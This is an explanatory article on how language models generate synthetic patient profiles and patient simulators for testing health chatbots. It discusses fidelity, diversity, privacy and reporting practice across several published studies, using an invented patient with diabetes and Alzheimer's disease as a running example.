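# Synthetic patient profiles written by language models for testing health chatbots: fidelity, diversity and privacy

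## What synthetic patient profiles are and why chatbots are tested on them

A synthetic patient profile describes an invented patient's age, sex, illnesses, medicines, current symptoms and living circumstances. Developers use these profiles to test health chatbots, which are programs that answer medical questions, take a patient's history or support carers. A second program plays the patient, the chatbot replies, and clinicians or other programs score the conversation. Developers increasingly use large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, to write the profiles.

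In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models in the role of doctor on 3,000 simulated patients. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the same 1,200 invented scenarios and scored them on triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care), among other things. Pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Researchers at the University of Oxford ran a trial to test whether such figures hold for real people.

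Tests on invented cases are more common than tests on real ones. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patients' data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. An earlier review, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, covered 519 studies up to February 2024 and found that 5% used real patient data and 3.3% involved conversation. The rise from 5% to 23% in the use of real patient data is at best a rough guide to how practice has changed, because three people sorted the studies for the earlier review and a language model helped sort them for the later one.

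### Record, profile and simulator

Joan Hale is an invented patient. She is 74, has had type 2 diabetes for fifteen years, and learned last spring that she has early Alzheimer's disease. She lives alone, and her daughter fills a pill box for her on Sundays. One of her tablets, glipizide, lowers blood sugar and can lower it too far. One morning she cannot remember whether she has taken it, and she asks a chatbot whether to take another. The safe answer depends on things she may not think to mention. Developers built MemoryCompanion, a chatbot for people with Alzheimer's disease and their carers, for people like her.

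Joan can exist in three easily confused forms: a synthetic health record, a synthetic patient profile and a patient simulator. An electronic health record is the digital file in which a clinic keeps a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and notes, much of it as codes, numbers and dates. A synthetic health record is an invented file of the same kind. Joan's would hold two diagnoses, a dose of glipizide and a column of blood sugar readings. Her synthetic patient profile is a text that may contain all of that, but it also describes the pill box, the daughter and the forgotten tablet. A patient simulator is a language model instructed to speak as the patient described in the profile.

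Vatanparvar and colleagues deliberately keep the three apart. The chatbot under test receives the structured record, but only the simulator receives the patient's story and personality, so the chatbot has to ask about them. In the psychiatric study *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a language model turns a source case into a profile, and a separate model call checks the profile against its source. The accepted profile then goes into the simulator's standing instructions, along with a policy on how much information the simulated patient should reveal at each turn.

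The same profile can therefore produce quite different conversations. The simulator in *MoBayes* (2026), which ran on GPT-5.4-nano, takes a clinical profile and uses a scheme with separate settings for recall (high or low) and confusion (none, moderate or high). Joan is a harder test with poor recall and moderate confusion than with a clear head, even though the facts about her health are the same.

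### Why developers seldom test on real records

Any large hospital has records of women much like Joan, but privacy law and the need for consent make those records hard to use for testing chatbots. In the United States, the Privacy Rule issued under HIPAA, a 1996 law, permits only certain uses and disclosures of health information that identifies a person. A patient who tells her doctor about a missed tablet has not agreed to let a chatbot company read about it. Asking thousands of patients for consent takes time, and it may be unclear whether a patient with dementia is able to give it.

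The usual way to protect privacy in real patient records is de-identification, the removal or alteration of details that point to a person. The US health department, HHS, recognises two methods. The data holder can remove eighteen listed kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and exact dates, as long as it does not know that the remaining data still identifies someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. HHS says some risk remains with either method.

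For that reason, even de-identified records usually come with conditions. MIT requires anyone who wants MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records, to take a training course, obtain approval and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet, the site that distributes the collection, explains in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) that the agreement forbids passing the data to third parties, including through the interfaces that programs use to send text to a company's model. PhysioNet strongly recommends using models that run on the researcher's own machines. It tells anyone who uses an outside service to verify that the service doesn't keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. This is awkward for chatbot developers because many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers.

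Even when the law permits their use, patient records make poor test material because rare combinations of illness and circumstance appear in them only a few times or not at all. Gong and colleagues found that even published teaching and examination cases were spread so unevenly across medical departments that they added synthetic cases to cover 21 specialties. Conversations with real patients are scarcer than records. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), which compares ten models as virtual patients, used dialogues with people acting as patients as its human standard because privacy rules so often make real dialogues unavailable.

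A record also can't be used to answer new questions. If the chatbot asks Joan whether she feels shaky, and no doctor asked her that on the day, the answer isn't in her file. A tester can't rerun the same morning with the daughter in the next room, or with insulin in place of glipizide. With a simulator, the tester can easily change one line of the profile, repeat the conversation enough times to allow for chance, and see whether the advice changes.

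### Generators before language models

Synthetic patients existed before language models. The best-known generator, Synthea, is an open-source program that builds health records from public statistics and hand-written rules. The US National Institutes of Health guide *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview* describes how it works. The program draws a person's sex, race and other traits to match census figures for a region, then simulates that person's life from birth. The person passes through disease modules, which are flow charts of states. Some states make the person wait a number of years, some hold the person until a condition is true, and others add a diagnosis to the record. Where the chart branches, the program picks a branch at random, using probabilities that the module's author took from published statistics or care guidelines. It then exports the whole history as a standard health record.

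Modules use no real patient's data, so they cannot leak any. However, someone has to write a module for each disease, which is laborious, and rarer and more complex conditions may have none.

A synthetic population can match real demographics and still have unrealistic clinical outcomes. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, examined about 1.2 million synthetic Massachusetts residents generated by Synthea. Their demographics were close to the state's: 51% were women, compared with 51.6% of real residents, and their average age was 40, compared with 39. But none of the synthetic patients with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with about 75% of real patients in Massachusetts, and none had a complication after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9% of real patients. Synthea's modules followed guidelines, which describe how care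 should go, and contained little about what happens when it goes differently. These results are for the 2019 version of Synthea, which had 38 modules.

Other generators learn their probabilities from real tables. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, compared several on more than 360,000 cases from a US cancer registry. The crudest draws each column separately, in its real proportions, and ignores how the columns hang together, which is how a generator comes to give a woman prostate cancer. A Bayesian network repairs this by making each variable depend on certain others, its "parents":

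$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{v} p(x_v \mid \mathbf{x}_{\text{pa}(v)})$$

The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its entries, each given the entries it depends on. The version in the study let each variable depend directly on at most one other. If diabetes and Alzheimer's disease both depend on age, the network loses any further link between the two diseases and will generate too many or too few women like Joan.

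Imputation methods treat sensitive values as missing and fill them with draws from a statistical model. Generative adversarial networks train two neural networks against each other, one producing records and the other learning to distinguish them from real ones. These methods adapt to a new disease more easily than hand-written rules do, but they require real patients' data, and most of their output is rows in a table.

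### What language models added and what they lost

A row in a table leaves out everyday details such as a patient's pill box. A developer can get such details from a language model by writing a prompt, the text to which the model responds. Given "Describe a woman of 74 with early Alzheimer's disease and diabetes who lives alone", the model describes her family, her routine and a worry in ordinary prose within seconds. The developer doesn't have to write a disease module or obtain a registry. Vatanparvar and colleagues used this method because writing by hand does not scale to hundreds of scenarios and templates lack the nuance of real drug regimens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short list of attributes for each patient, and a single call returned a story and a record with medicines and doses.

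The developer can also put one or more sample profiles into the prompt for the model to imitate, which doesn't change the model itself. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen texts, such as clinical notes, which changes the internal numbers that determine what it writes. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 44 of 59 biomedical studies up to April 2025 relied on prompting and about a fifth on fine-tuning. Of the 59 studies, 78% produced free text.

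What went missing is any knowledge of the odds. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It gives each candidate for the next piece a score $z_i$, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks at random according to them, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the picks are:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising a language model's temperature makes its patient profiles more varied without bringing the mix closer to the real population. Suppose the model is about to write a dementia patient's age and has only two candidates, 74 with probability 0.8 and 58 with probability 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. None of these matches the real share of younger patients, except by accident, because they are word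 probabilities the model learned from its training text. Changing the wording of the prompt can also shift them.

Developers can read the probability of each branch in a Synthea module, but with a language model they have to generate many profiles, count how often each characteristic appears and compare the counts with data from real patients.

Some developers control some of the traits themselves. Vatanparvar and colleagues randomly draw the condition, its severity, the age group, the sex and several other traits using weights they set, and leave the rest to the model. They therefore know the odds of the drawn traits, but not those of the medicines or family details, which the model chooses. Because the draws are independent, about 2% of the patients are contradictory, such as a male patient in a pregnancy scenario. The team kept these to see whether a chatbot would notice.

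### Fidelity, diversity and privacy

A good set of profiles needs fidelity, diversity and privacy. Fidelity means likeness to real patients. Record fidelity covers facts and statistics, such as whether a doctor would prescribe Joan's dose and whether diabetes is as common among the invented patients as among real ones. Behavioural fidelity is about whether the simulator playing Joan forgets, wanders off topic and holds things back as a woman in her condition would.

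Diversity also has two senses, representativeness and coverage, and a set of profiles can have one without the other. A set is representative if groups appear in it in their real proportions. It has coverage if every group that matters to the test appears often enough for the tester to measure how the chatbot treats it. A representative set of a hundred patients might well include no one like Joan. Vatanparvar and colleagues chose coverage and made two-thirds of their scenarios complicated, with several illnesses or many medicines, which they describe as a deliberate departure from the natural mix.

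Privacy requires that nobody can learn anything about a real patient from the profiles. This becomes hard to ensure when a developer copies details from real patients to make the invented ones more realistic.

Suppose Joan is a close copy of a real woman in a district of a million people, where, to use made-up round numbers, 5,000 are women aged 74. If one in five of these women has diabetes, 1,000 remain. If one in 40 of those has early Alzheimer's disease, 25 remain, and if one in five of those lives alone and takes glipizide, five remain. Adding that she once gave birth to quintuplets leaves one. HHS gives an unusually large multiple birth as an example of an event that can identify a patient without a name, because newspapers will have reported it. Ordinary details can also be enough. By the estimates HHS cites, the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique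 for over half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three ZIP code digits are unique for about 0.04%. To identify the woman, someone would also need a source with names to match against, such as a voter roll or an old newspaper.

The profile can omit the quintuplets because the advice about the tablet does not depend on them. The other details are harder to remove. A second dose would be much less dangerous if Joan took a drug that seldom causes low blood sugar instead of glipizide, and if she had a husband, he could count the pills. These details make her profile worth testing, but they also narrow the thousand women to five, and each further detail copied for fidelity reduces that number again.

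Covering rare kinds of patients makes this problem worse. A profile of a common kind of patient can blend thousands of records, but a profile of a rare kind has to draw on a few, from the people who are easiest to recognise. Synthea avoids the problem by using no real person's record, but this makes some of its patients less realistic, such as those with permanently high blood pressure. A language model given only a one-line prompt appears to avoid it too, but the model learned to write from text by and about real people, some of them patients.

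## How a language model is made to write thousands of patient profiles

A developer can ask a language model a thousand times for a patient with Alzheimer's disease, but this leaves the other details of each patient to the model, and many of the profiles may be nearly identical. Developers have found several ways to set some of those details themselves.

### A fixed structure and a bulk request

*MemoryCompanion* (Zheng, Heo and Fang, 2023) left nearly all the decisions to the model. Its chatbot for people like Joan Hale speaks in the cloned voice of someone the patient knows. The chatbot needs details of the patient's life, so the program adds a patient profile to every question it sends to the model.

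The team had few real profiles to work with. They took some from three publications, including a case report of a 37-year-old with Alzheimer's disease and a case study of "Mr. A", a 68-year-old engineer. From these they developed a case structure, which is a list of headings to fill in for every profile. The headings cover age and ethnicity, then medical history, family, work and interests, and finally the patient's present difficulties, hopes and state of mind. The team gave this structure to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, and told it to write 10,000 realistic cases like the published ones.

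One generated profile describes Linda Williams, a 73-year-old former librarian in Atlanta who bakes for her neighbours and belongs to a church choir. She has begun to forget the words of songs, and she once left the oven on. Her son Terrence is a software engineer in San Francisco. These details are believable, but the entry for her medical condition is just "Alzheimer's", whereas Mr. A's profile lists high blood pressure, trouble naming pictured objects and a slight tremor in his arms. A tester can use Linda's profile to check whether a chatbot correctly states where her son lives, but not whether it gives safe advice about her medicines, because the profile mentions none.

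Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, on patient cases. They picked 100 of the 10,000 cases at random, asked the chatbot nine questions for each and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Three questions were about the patient's name, family and home, and three were small talk, such as what to do today. In two others, the patient mentioned a friend's death or said she missed her family. The last was about her time as an astronaut, a false memory that the chatbot should correct. The team reports that the chatbot reliably got names and families right and corrected the false memory gently, but that its small talk did not always sound human.

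These scores are weak evidence of how the chatbot would do with real patients. Zheng and colleagues do not mention keeping the 100 test cases separate from the fine-tuning cases, so the chatbot may have trained on some of its test patients. Even without any overlap, the profile was in the prompt, so a correct answer to "What is my name?" shows only that the chatbot can find a detail in the text it was given. The team does not say who or what gave the scores, and it did not compare the 10,000 cases with real patients. One of the three patients in its demonstration videos is 24 and has just finished university, although Alzheimer's disease is very rare even at 37.

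The case structure has a heading for age but doesn't specify which ages to use or how often. It therefore works as an unsteered prompt, one that leaves out patients' age, sex, ethnicity and other traits, so the mix of patients depends on the model's own tendencies.

Asking for profiles in bulk can also lead to repetition. Linda's profile is about 200 words long, so 10,000 like it would total about two million words, far more than GPT-4 could write in one reply. The team must have repeated or continued the request many times, but does not say how. The method matters because a model has no record in a new conversation of the patients it wrote in the last one. It starts from the same probabilities each time, so it can easily write the same librarian again under another name.

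### Traits drawn by code

Warner, LeDue and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator*, did not let the model choose the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. They wanted synthetic patients for psychiatric intake interviews in Vancouver. A psychiatrist gave them a mock interview and an intake questionnaire, which they turned into a bank of 47 questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in December 2024, drafted a profile template with a place for every answer, and the team corrected the template by hand.

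For each patient, ordinary code then fills in part of the template. It draws age, ethnicity, relationship status, children and disability at random, using probabilities from Canadian official statistics. A free program called Faker supplies names, addresses and occupations, and the team weighted its lists of names by each ethnic group's share of the census. Llama writes the rest, such as family history, injuries, interests and daily habits, and is instructed to stay consistent with the traits already filled in. Generating 1,000 profiles took about three hours on one workstation with two graphics cards.

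The team compared 1,000 of these patients with the official figures by means of a chi-square test:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the number of profiles in category $i$, such as an age group, and $E_i$ is the number expected from the official figures. A poor match gives a large total. The p-value is the chance of a total at least that large if the profiles follow the official mix, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign that they don't. Warner and colleagues got p-values of 0.16 for ethnicity, 0.65 for age and 0.36 for type of disability, so they found no significant difference.

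The match proves little, because the code drew the traits from those same figures. The test is worth running because it can catch a mistyped table or a faulty sampler, but any working program will produce a match. For the ten types of disability, a faultless sampler would give a chi-square of 9 on average, one less than the number of categories, and the team got 9.83. For relationship status by age and sex, the team had to estimate some of the "real" figures itself, so the match there (p = 0.97) is partly a match with its own estimates. The test also doesn't cover anything Llama wrote, so the results would have been the same even if Llama had described every unmarried patient as having a husband.

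The census describes everyone in the region, but people who see a psychiatrist are not a random sample of that population. A developer could instead match the profiles to a cohort of patients, such as the US research programme All of Us. Diagnosis, the trait that matters most in a psychiatric test, is not based on population figures here. ChatGPT drafted a list of conditions with their usual medicines, the team corrected it, and the code randomly gives each patient up to three conditions, regardless of age or sex.

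Warner and colleagues also measured how varied the writing was, with a score called Distinct-1:

$$\text{Distinct-1} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

"She walks and she reads" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8, about the same as the average for the profiles (0.79). The team calculated the score for each patient separately, so a thousand copies of one profile could have the same average as a thousand different profiles. The score also tends to drop as a text gets longer and common words repeat, which makes short profiles look more varied.

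Their other measure, the Duplicate Ratio, does compare patients, by calculating the share of answers that recur word for word. The ratio was low for most parts of the profile but higher for work history, past relationships and ways of relaxing. It misses many repeats because it counts only exact copies, so "yoga and walking" and "walking and yoga" are treated as different answers. Warner and colleagues suggest keeping a running list of the ways of relaxing that the model has already used, to steer it towards others.

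### Building Joan Hale's profile

The code draws the traits of Joan, an example patient, in an order that lets later traits depend on earlier ones.

| Trait | Odds depend on | Value for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | regional population | woman, 74 |
| Long-term illness | age, sex | type 2 diabetes for 15 years |
| Memory | age, diabetes | early Alzheimer's disease, diagnosed last spring |
| Home | age, sex | lives alone |
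| Family help | home | daughter, on Sundays |
| Diabetes medicine | illnesses | glipizide, 5 mg before breakfast |
| Reason for asking | medicine, memory | unsure whether she took today's tablet |

Each draw is random but weighted by how common each option is. Suppose that 45% of women of Joan's age live with a partner, 40% live alone and 15% live with someone else (made-up figures). The code picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.45 or lower, Joan lives with a partner. If it is between 0.45 and 0.85, she lives alone, and if it is higher, she lives with someone else. Her number is 0.62, so she lives alone.

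The code then pastes the traits into a prompt:

> Write a profile of one invented patient in at most 80 words, followed by a list of her medicines. Treat the traits below as fixed and do not add any diagnosis or medicine. The patient is a 74-year-old woman who has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. She also has early Alzheimer's disease, diagnosed last spring. She lives alone, and her daughter helps on Sundays. She takes 5 mg of glipizide before breakfast. This morning she is unsure whether she took her tablet.

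A model might answer:

> Joan Hale worked in a school kitchen until she retired. She has lived alone since her husband died. On Sundays her daughter fills a pill box for the week. Joan learned last spring that she has early Alzheimer's disease. This morning she skipped breakfast, and she cannot remember whether she took her tablet. Her medicines are glipizide 5 mg before breakfast and metformin 500 mg with the evening meal.

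Next, an automatic check compares the list of medicines with the draw and correctly sends the profile back because it includes metformin, which was not in the draw. Many people with diabetes take metformin, so it probably appeared often alongside glipizide in the model's training data. Another check looks for housemates in the profiles of people who live alone by searching for words such as "husband". It wrongly flags Joan's profile, which mentions her late husband.

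A crude rule like this can undo the careful sampling. If 500 of 1,000 patients live alone and the rule removes 200 of them because they are widowed, without replacing them, people living alone make up 300 of the remaining 800, or 37.5% instead of 50%, and the widowed patients are gone. It is safer to keep the traits, tell the model what was wrong and ask for a new text. This preserves the 50%, although the new texts will avoid mentioning dead husbands.

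No check catches the skipped breakfast, which may be the most important fact in the profile because glipizide is more likely to push blood sugar too low when the patient hasn't eaten. The model made up this detail, so nobody set how often it should appear. If it matters to the test, it belongs in the table of traits.

### A life story for each set of traits

A list of traits leaves gaps, which the patient simulator fills during the conversation. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) reported this problem in *MindEval*, after building a test for mental-health chatbots at the company Sword Health. Their code draws a long list of traits for each patient, including sleep, outlook and conversational style. Some draws depend on others, so that an unmarried patient can't live with a spouse. Even so, the simulator often used "a small set of generic background stories and events". If a chatbot asks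 about the patient's childhood and the profile doesn't describe it, the simulator has to invent one, and it tends to produce the most likely one.

The team therefore had GPT-5 Chat write a four-paragraph backstory for each patient before any conversation. It covers the patient's early life, how the symptoms developed and why the patient is seeking help now. Clinical psychologists worked on the prompt. In the published example, the traits describe Dennis as a dental assistant with severe depression and anxiety who lives with a cat and wakes at three every night. The backstory adds a family that criticised his sexuality, a spell of underemployment in his mid-thirties, and dishes that now sit in the sink for days. If a chatbot asks about any of these details, the simulator has the same answer each time.

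Pombal and colleagues don't report how many patients shared a history before or after the change, so their finding is an observation from reading many conversations. They did read and categorize the 50 finished patients. About 20% had emotionally absent parents, about 20% had experienced money troubles, and about 8% (four patients) had lost a long-term partner. They add that these shares don't necessarily represent any real population.

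Backstories can also become generic. The prompt for GPT-5 Chat contains one example profile, about a person who copes by keeping busy until that stops helping, and who is worn down by seeming composed while feeling unsettled. Dennis's backstory ends in much the same way. He has kept busy, his old ways of coping rarely bring relief, and the gap between how he seems and how he feels exhausts him. Some of this was already in his traits, which include outward cheer, private worry and a liking for staying busy, so we can't tell from one profile how much came from the example. Comparing the last paragraphs of all 50 profiles would be a better test. To guard against this, a developer can use a different example in each prompt.

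Pombal and colleagues found that simulators with detailed profiles often turned into caricatures. For example, a 60-year-old lawyer with a traumatic old case sounded ominous and pensive throughout. When the team added stricter style rules, the patients became too alike again.

### Rewriting what real people wrote

Several of the same researchers later used seed data, which are real records, case reports or posts that a developer gives the model as examples or raw material. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a safety program that monitors conversations for signs that the user may harm themselves or someone else. They took 583 narratives from CRADLE Bench, a collection of Reddit posts about mental health.

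GPT-5 Chat rewrote the narratives as scenarios told from the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the traits it could find or infer, such as gender, relationship status and severity of symptoms. Code drew the missing traits at random, using odds from population statistics, and Sonnet combined everything into a single background story for each profile. This produced 200 profiles.

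Areias and colleagues counted six traits for each of the 200 patients, 1,200 in all, and traced only 536 (44.7%) to the real posts. The paper gives this figure as 55.3%, which is actually the share that did not come from the posts. The posts mainly contribute events, such as particular quarrels and losses, that a table of traits would not contain.

Traits drawn by the sampler can also conflict with traits extracted from posts. Of the 200 patients, 23 are over 65, but only four are retired. This is probably because some traits came from posts by younger people and others from the sampler, though the team's tables don't show which. Comparing age with employment would have revealed the mismatch.

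The model rewrote the harm-to-others narratives more heavily, retelling them from the viewpoint of the person who intends the harm. The events may still be real, but the model invented the way this person talks, which matters because the safety program has to recognise danger mostly from what people say. Seed data also carries a privacy risk, since details of a real post can survive the rewriting.

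### Building a patient from medical knowledge

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, tried to get clinical detail without using any patient's record as a seed. Their program builds a patient in four steps, and each step uses the results of the ones before it:

$$p(\mathcal{P}\mid c) = p(\mathcal{O}\mid c)\; p(\mathcal{B}\mid \mathcal{O})\; p(\mathcal{S}\mid \mathcal{B},\mathcal{O})\; p(\mathcal{E}\mid \mathcal{S},\mathcal{B},\mathcal{O})$$

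Each profile starts from a disease, which in one example is pneumonia. A language model reads medical reference works and condenses them into an outline of the disease's typical symptoms at each level of severity, its warning signs and things that can't occur together. Code then draws the patient's background traits, much as in the Canadian system. The patient in this example is a 21-year-old man who lives in the country, smokes and has a mild case. The model writes symptoms that fit these traits and the outline: a cold five days ago, then a cough with yellow phlegm and a slight fever. Finally, it writes examination results, including a white cell count of 11.6, a little above the normal range of 4 to 10, and an X-ray showing a patch in the lower right lung.

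After every step, code checks whatever a rule can express, and GPT-4.1 looks for contradictions that are hard to put into a rule. The code checks that body mass index agrees with height and weight, that symptoms begin before the diagnosis, and that laboratory values fall in the range expected for the disease and its severity. When a section fails, the model rewrites it, up to three times. Lai and colleagues produced 60,000 records covering 98 diseases this way.

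They compared the method with simply asking the same model for a record. With GPT-5, the method raised the score for consistency, or how well the parts of a record fit together, from 71% to 99%, and completeness from 76% to almost 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by similar amounts. However, GPT-4.1 gave these scores and had also decided which records to send back, so the finished records had already passed a check by the model that scored them. It is hard to tell how much this matters, but in a trial where GPT-4.1 also wrote the records, leaving out its own check lowered consistency from 96% to 85%, while leaving out the coded rules lowered it to 89%.

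Doctors' opinions are better evidence. Four physicians judged whether each record was written by a person or a machine, without being told which. They judged 61% of the Patient-Zero records to be written by a person, compared with 75% of the real ones. They also rated the Patient-Zero records more complete, with a score of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.15 for the real ones. One physician called the treatment plan in a real record "very chaotic".

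This tidiness is a defect in records meant for testing a chatbot, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are idealised. Two rejected cases show how it arises. The program threw out a man of 76 with "mild" bowel cancer because he had lost three kilos and was anaemic, and a woman with early cirrhosis of the liver because her belly felt swollen although she had no fluid in it. Her swelling could have come from gas or weight, and a real patient would quite likely mention it without explaining it. GPT-4.1 also made plain mistakes, such as flagging a contradiction between a narrowed heart valve and a record with no known valve disease from birth, although people can develop a narrowed valve late in life. Such a filter would probably reject a patient like Joan, who leaves things out and gets them in the wrong order.

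The claim that the patients match the real population has the same weakness as the Canadian claim. Lai and colleagues compared 200 generated patients on nine traits with 2,000 random draws from their own table of odds, and all nine matched. They also looked at combinations of traits. High blood pressure affected 24% of patients who were both old and obese and 4% of a low-risk group, a difference in the direction any doctor would expect, but they didn't compare these rates with measured ones.

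Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the synthetic records raised its score on 200 medical exam questions from 61% to 85%, slightly more than training on real records did. The synthetic records therefore contain a good deal of medical knowledge, but this test doesn't show whether they resemble real patients. The team says it used no patient's record as a seed, yet it lists one Chinese medical database both as a source of knowledge for the generator and as a collection of real records for comparison. It would help to know which parts of that database the generator used.

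### What a study should publish

Readers can judge a set of profiles only if they know how the developer made it. They most need the full prompt, including any example profile, because the example may influence every patient. Zheng and colleagues published their case structure and promised to release their 10,000 cases, but they described their request to GPT-4 without printing it. Pombal and colleagues released their prompts, so anyone can compare Dennis with the example. When code picks traits at random, readers need the tables of probabilities as much as the prompt.

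The exact version of the model matters because companies withdraw models or change them without changing their names. Lai and colleagues give dated versions for some of their models, such as the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5. Pombal and colleagues are less precise, naming the model that wrote their backstories as "GPT-5 Chat". An open model such as Llama 3.3 can be downloaded and run again years later. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, publishing the profiles themselves is the surest option. Areias and colleagues did this, though they kept their code private. They also followed CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice.

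Studies often don't report the temperature used to write the profiles, though some report it for other steps. Warner and colleagues give a temperature of 0.9 for the models that hold the interview, but none for the model that writes the profiles. Lai and colleagues give it for the model that checks the records, but not for the models that write them. Without it, a reader who gets more repetitive patients from the same prompt can't tell whether a different temperature is the cause.

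Developers should also publish their rejection rules and the number of profiles each rule removed. Lai and colleagues print many of their rules and some of the rejected cases. Without these, a doctor could not object that the woman with the swollen belly was an ordinary patient. Developers should also break the rejections down by age, sex and the other drawn traits. If a rule removes 40% of the people who live alone and hardly anyone else, they can then see this before any patient uses the chatbot.

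## How profiles are turned into test conversations

To test a chatbot on Joan Hale, a developer pastes her profile into a language model's system prompt and tells the model to play Joan. This patient simulator opens the conversation as Joan, writing that she can't remember whether she took her morning tablet. A short program relays messages between the simulator and the chatbot until a stopping rule ends the conversation. A clinician or another language model then reads the transcript and scores the chatbot.

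The scorer can use the profile as an answer key. In her profile, Joan takes glipizide and has skipped breakfast, but the chatbot learns this only if it asks or she mentions it. A good chatbot finds out what the tablet is and whether she has eaten, and tells her not to take another until someone has checked the pill box. In a real conversation, the scorer has no answer key because they don't know what the patient left out.

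The score also depends on the simulator. If the simulator's first message mentions the skipped breakfast, even a careless chatbot will do well. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* calls the simulator part of the measuring instrument, because its replies determine what an interviewer can find out and how much work that takes.

### Stopping and scoring

Sabour, NG and Huang (2026) built *PatientHub*, which brings 16 published simulators of mental-health patients into one program so that researchers can run them all through the same loop. In their demonstration, conversations could last up to 15 turns, and a moderator prompted both sides to wrap up at turn 13. They paired four simulators with an ordinary therapist model and with one told to be dismissive and cold. Only one of the four could end a session itself, and it left the cold therapist after about five turns on average, as a real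 patient might. A simulator that can't leave gives a bad chatbot more chances to recover than a real patient would.

Their program lets a grading model answer four kinds of question. For Joan, a yes-or-no question might be whether the chatbot asked if she had eaten. The grader could also rate the clarity of the advice from 1 to 5, or label the advice as safe, unsafe or unclear. For the fourth kind, the grader copies out passages, such as any sentence in which the simulator contradicts the profile. A developer can check a copied passage against the transcript in seconds, but a rating is harder to check.

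### Keeping the simulator from inventing or reciting facts

A simulator can spoil a test by making up facts. In *Simulating Diverse Patient Populations Using Patient Vignettes and Large Language Models*, Denecke and Reichenpfader (2024) of Bern University of Applied Sciences made an early attempt to simulate a patient with GPT-4. They wrote one description of a patient with a headache and a fever and had GPT-4 answer eleven questions from a standard medical interview as that patient. With the full description, seven of the eleven answers contained only facts from it. When they cut the medical information down to the current symptoms, only one answer did, and the average answer grew from 53 words to 78.

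The prompt told GPT-4 to invent details missing from the description. Denecke and Reichenpfader judged every answer realistic, although neither has medical training. But a realistic invention can still make the answer key wrong. If Joan's profile did not mention breakfast and the simulator added that she had eaten porridge and toast, a second tablet would become less dangerous, and the scorer might not notice.

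Some developers now tell the simulator to admit ignorance when the profile leaves something out. In *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, simulated patients asked about a symptom their profile doesn't mention say that they are unsure or haven't noticed it. "I'm not sure" leaves the question open, but "I haven't noticed any dizziness" is evidence that the patient isn't dizzy, which the profile never specified.

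Simulators more often spoil a test by saying too much. *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with chest pain. When the doctor asks what brings him in, a typical simulator says that the pain began 3.3 hours ago and scores 8 out of 10. It then lists his blood pressure, his medicines with doses, his drinking and his father's death from a heart attack at 62, leaving the doctor nothing to ask.

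Developers limit this with extra instructions about how the patient behaves. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain care to patients leaving hospital, has settings for health literacy (how well a person understands and uses medical information) and recall, along with five personalities. One of these, the "minimizer", plays down symptoms and resists being told that the illness is serious. Even the neutral patient is told to answer only what the clinician asks.

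Fixed instructions can't make a patient's mood change as the conversation goes on. In *EmoPatient* (2026), which simulates people with advanced cancer, a separate component called the Emotion Director works out the patient's emotional state from the latest exchange and steers the next reply. Style is a problem too. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) tested a range of models playing Chinese patients and found that most sounded too formal and lacked individual personality.

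### Patients With Personality

Schlager and colleagues gave each simulated patient a setting on each of six personality traits from a psychological model called HEXACO: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Their program uses these traits to maintain a hidden state, which determines at each turn both how the patient talks and which facts the simulator may reveal.

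The facts are divided into groups, and the doctor has to ask for them. The patient reveals little in response to a vague question and more when questions are repeated or targeted. The man with chest pain now opens with "My chest hurts!" When the doctor asks when it started, he says it was a few hours ago but he doesn't remember exactly. Asked about heart problems in the family, he says that his father "had something with his heart". Under this rule, Joan would probably mention the skipped breakfast only if the chatbot asked about food.

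The team tested the simulator on 30 real primary-care visits from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nine clinicians rated 540 conversations without knowing which were real. They judged 75% of the new simulator's conversations realistic, compared with at most 30% for earlier simulators, and almost never found its simulated patients too informative. These patients also revealed facts at about the same pace as real patients, while those in earlier simulators revealed most of their facts near the start.

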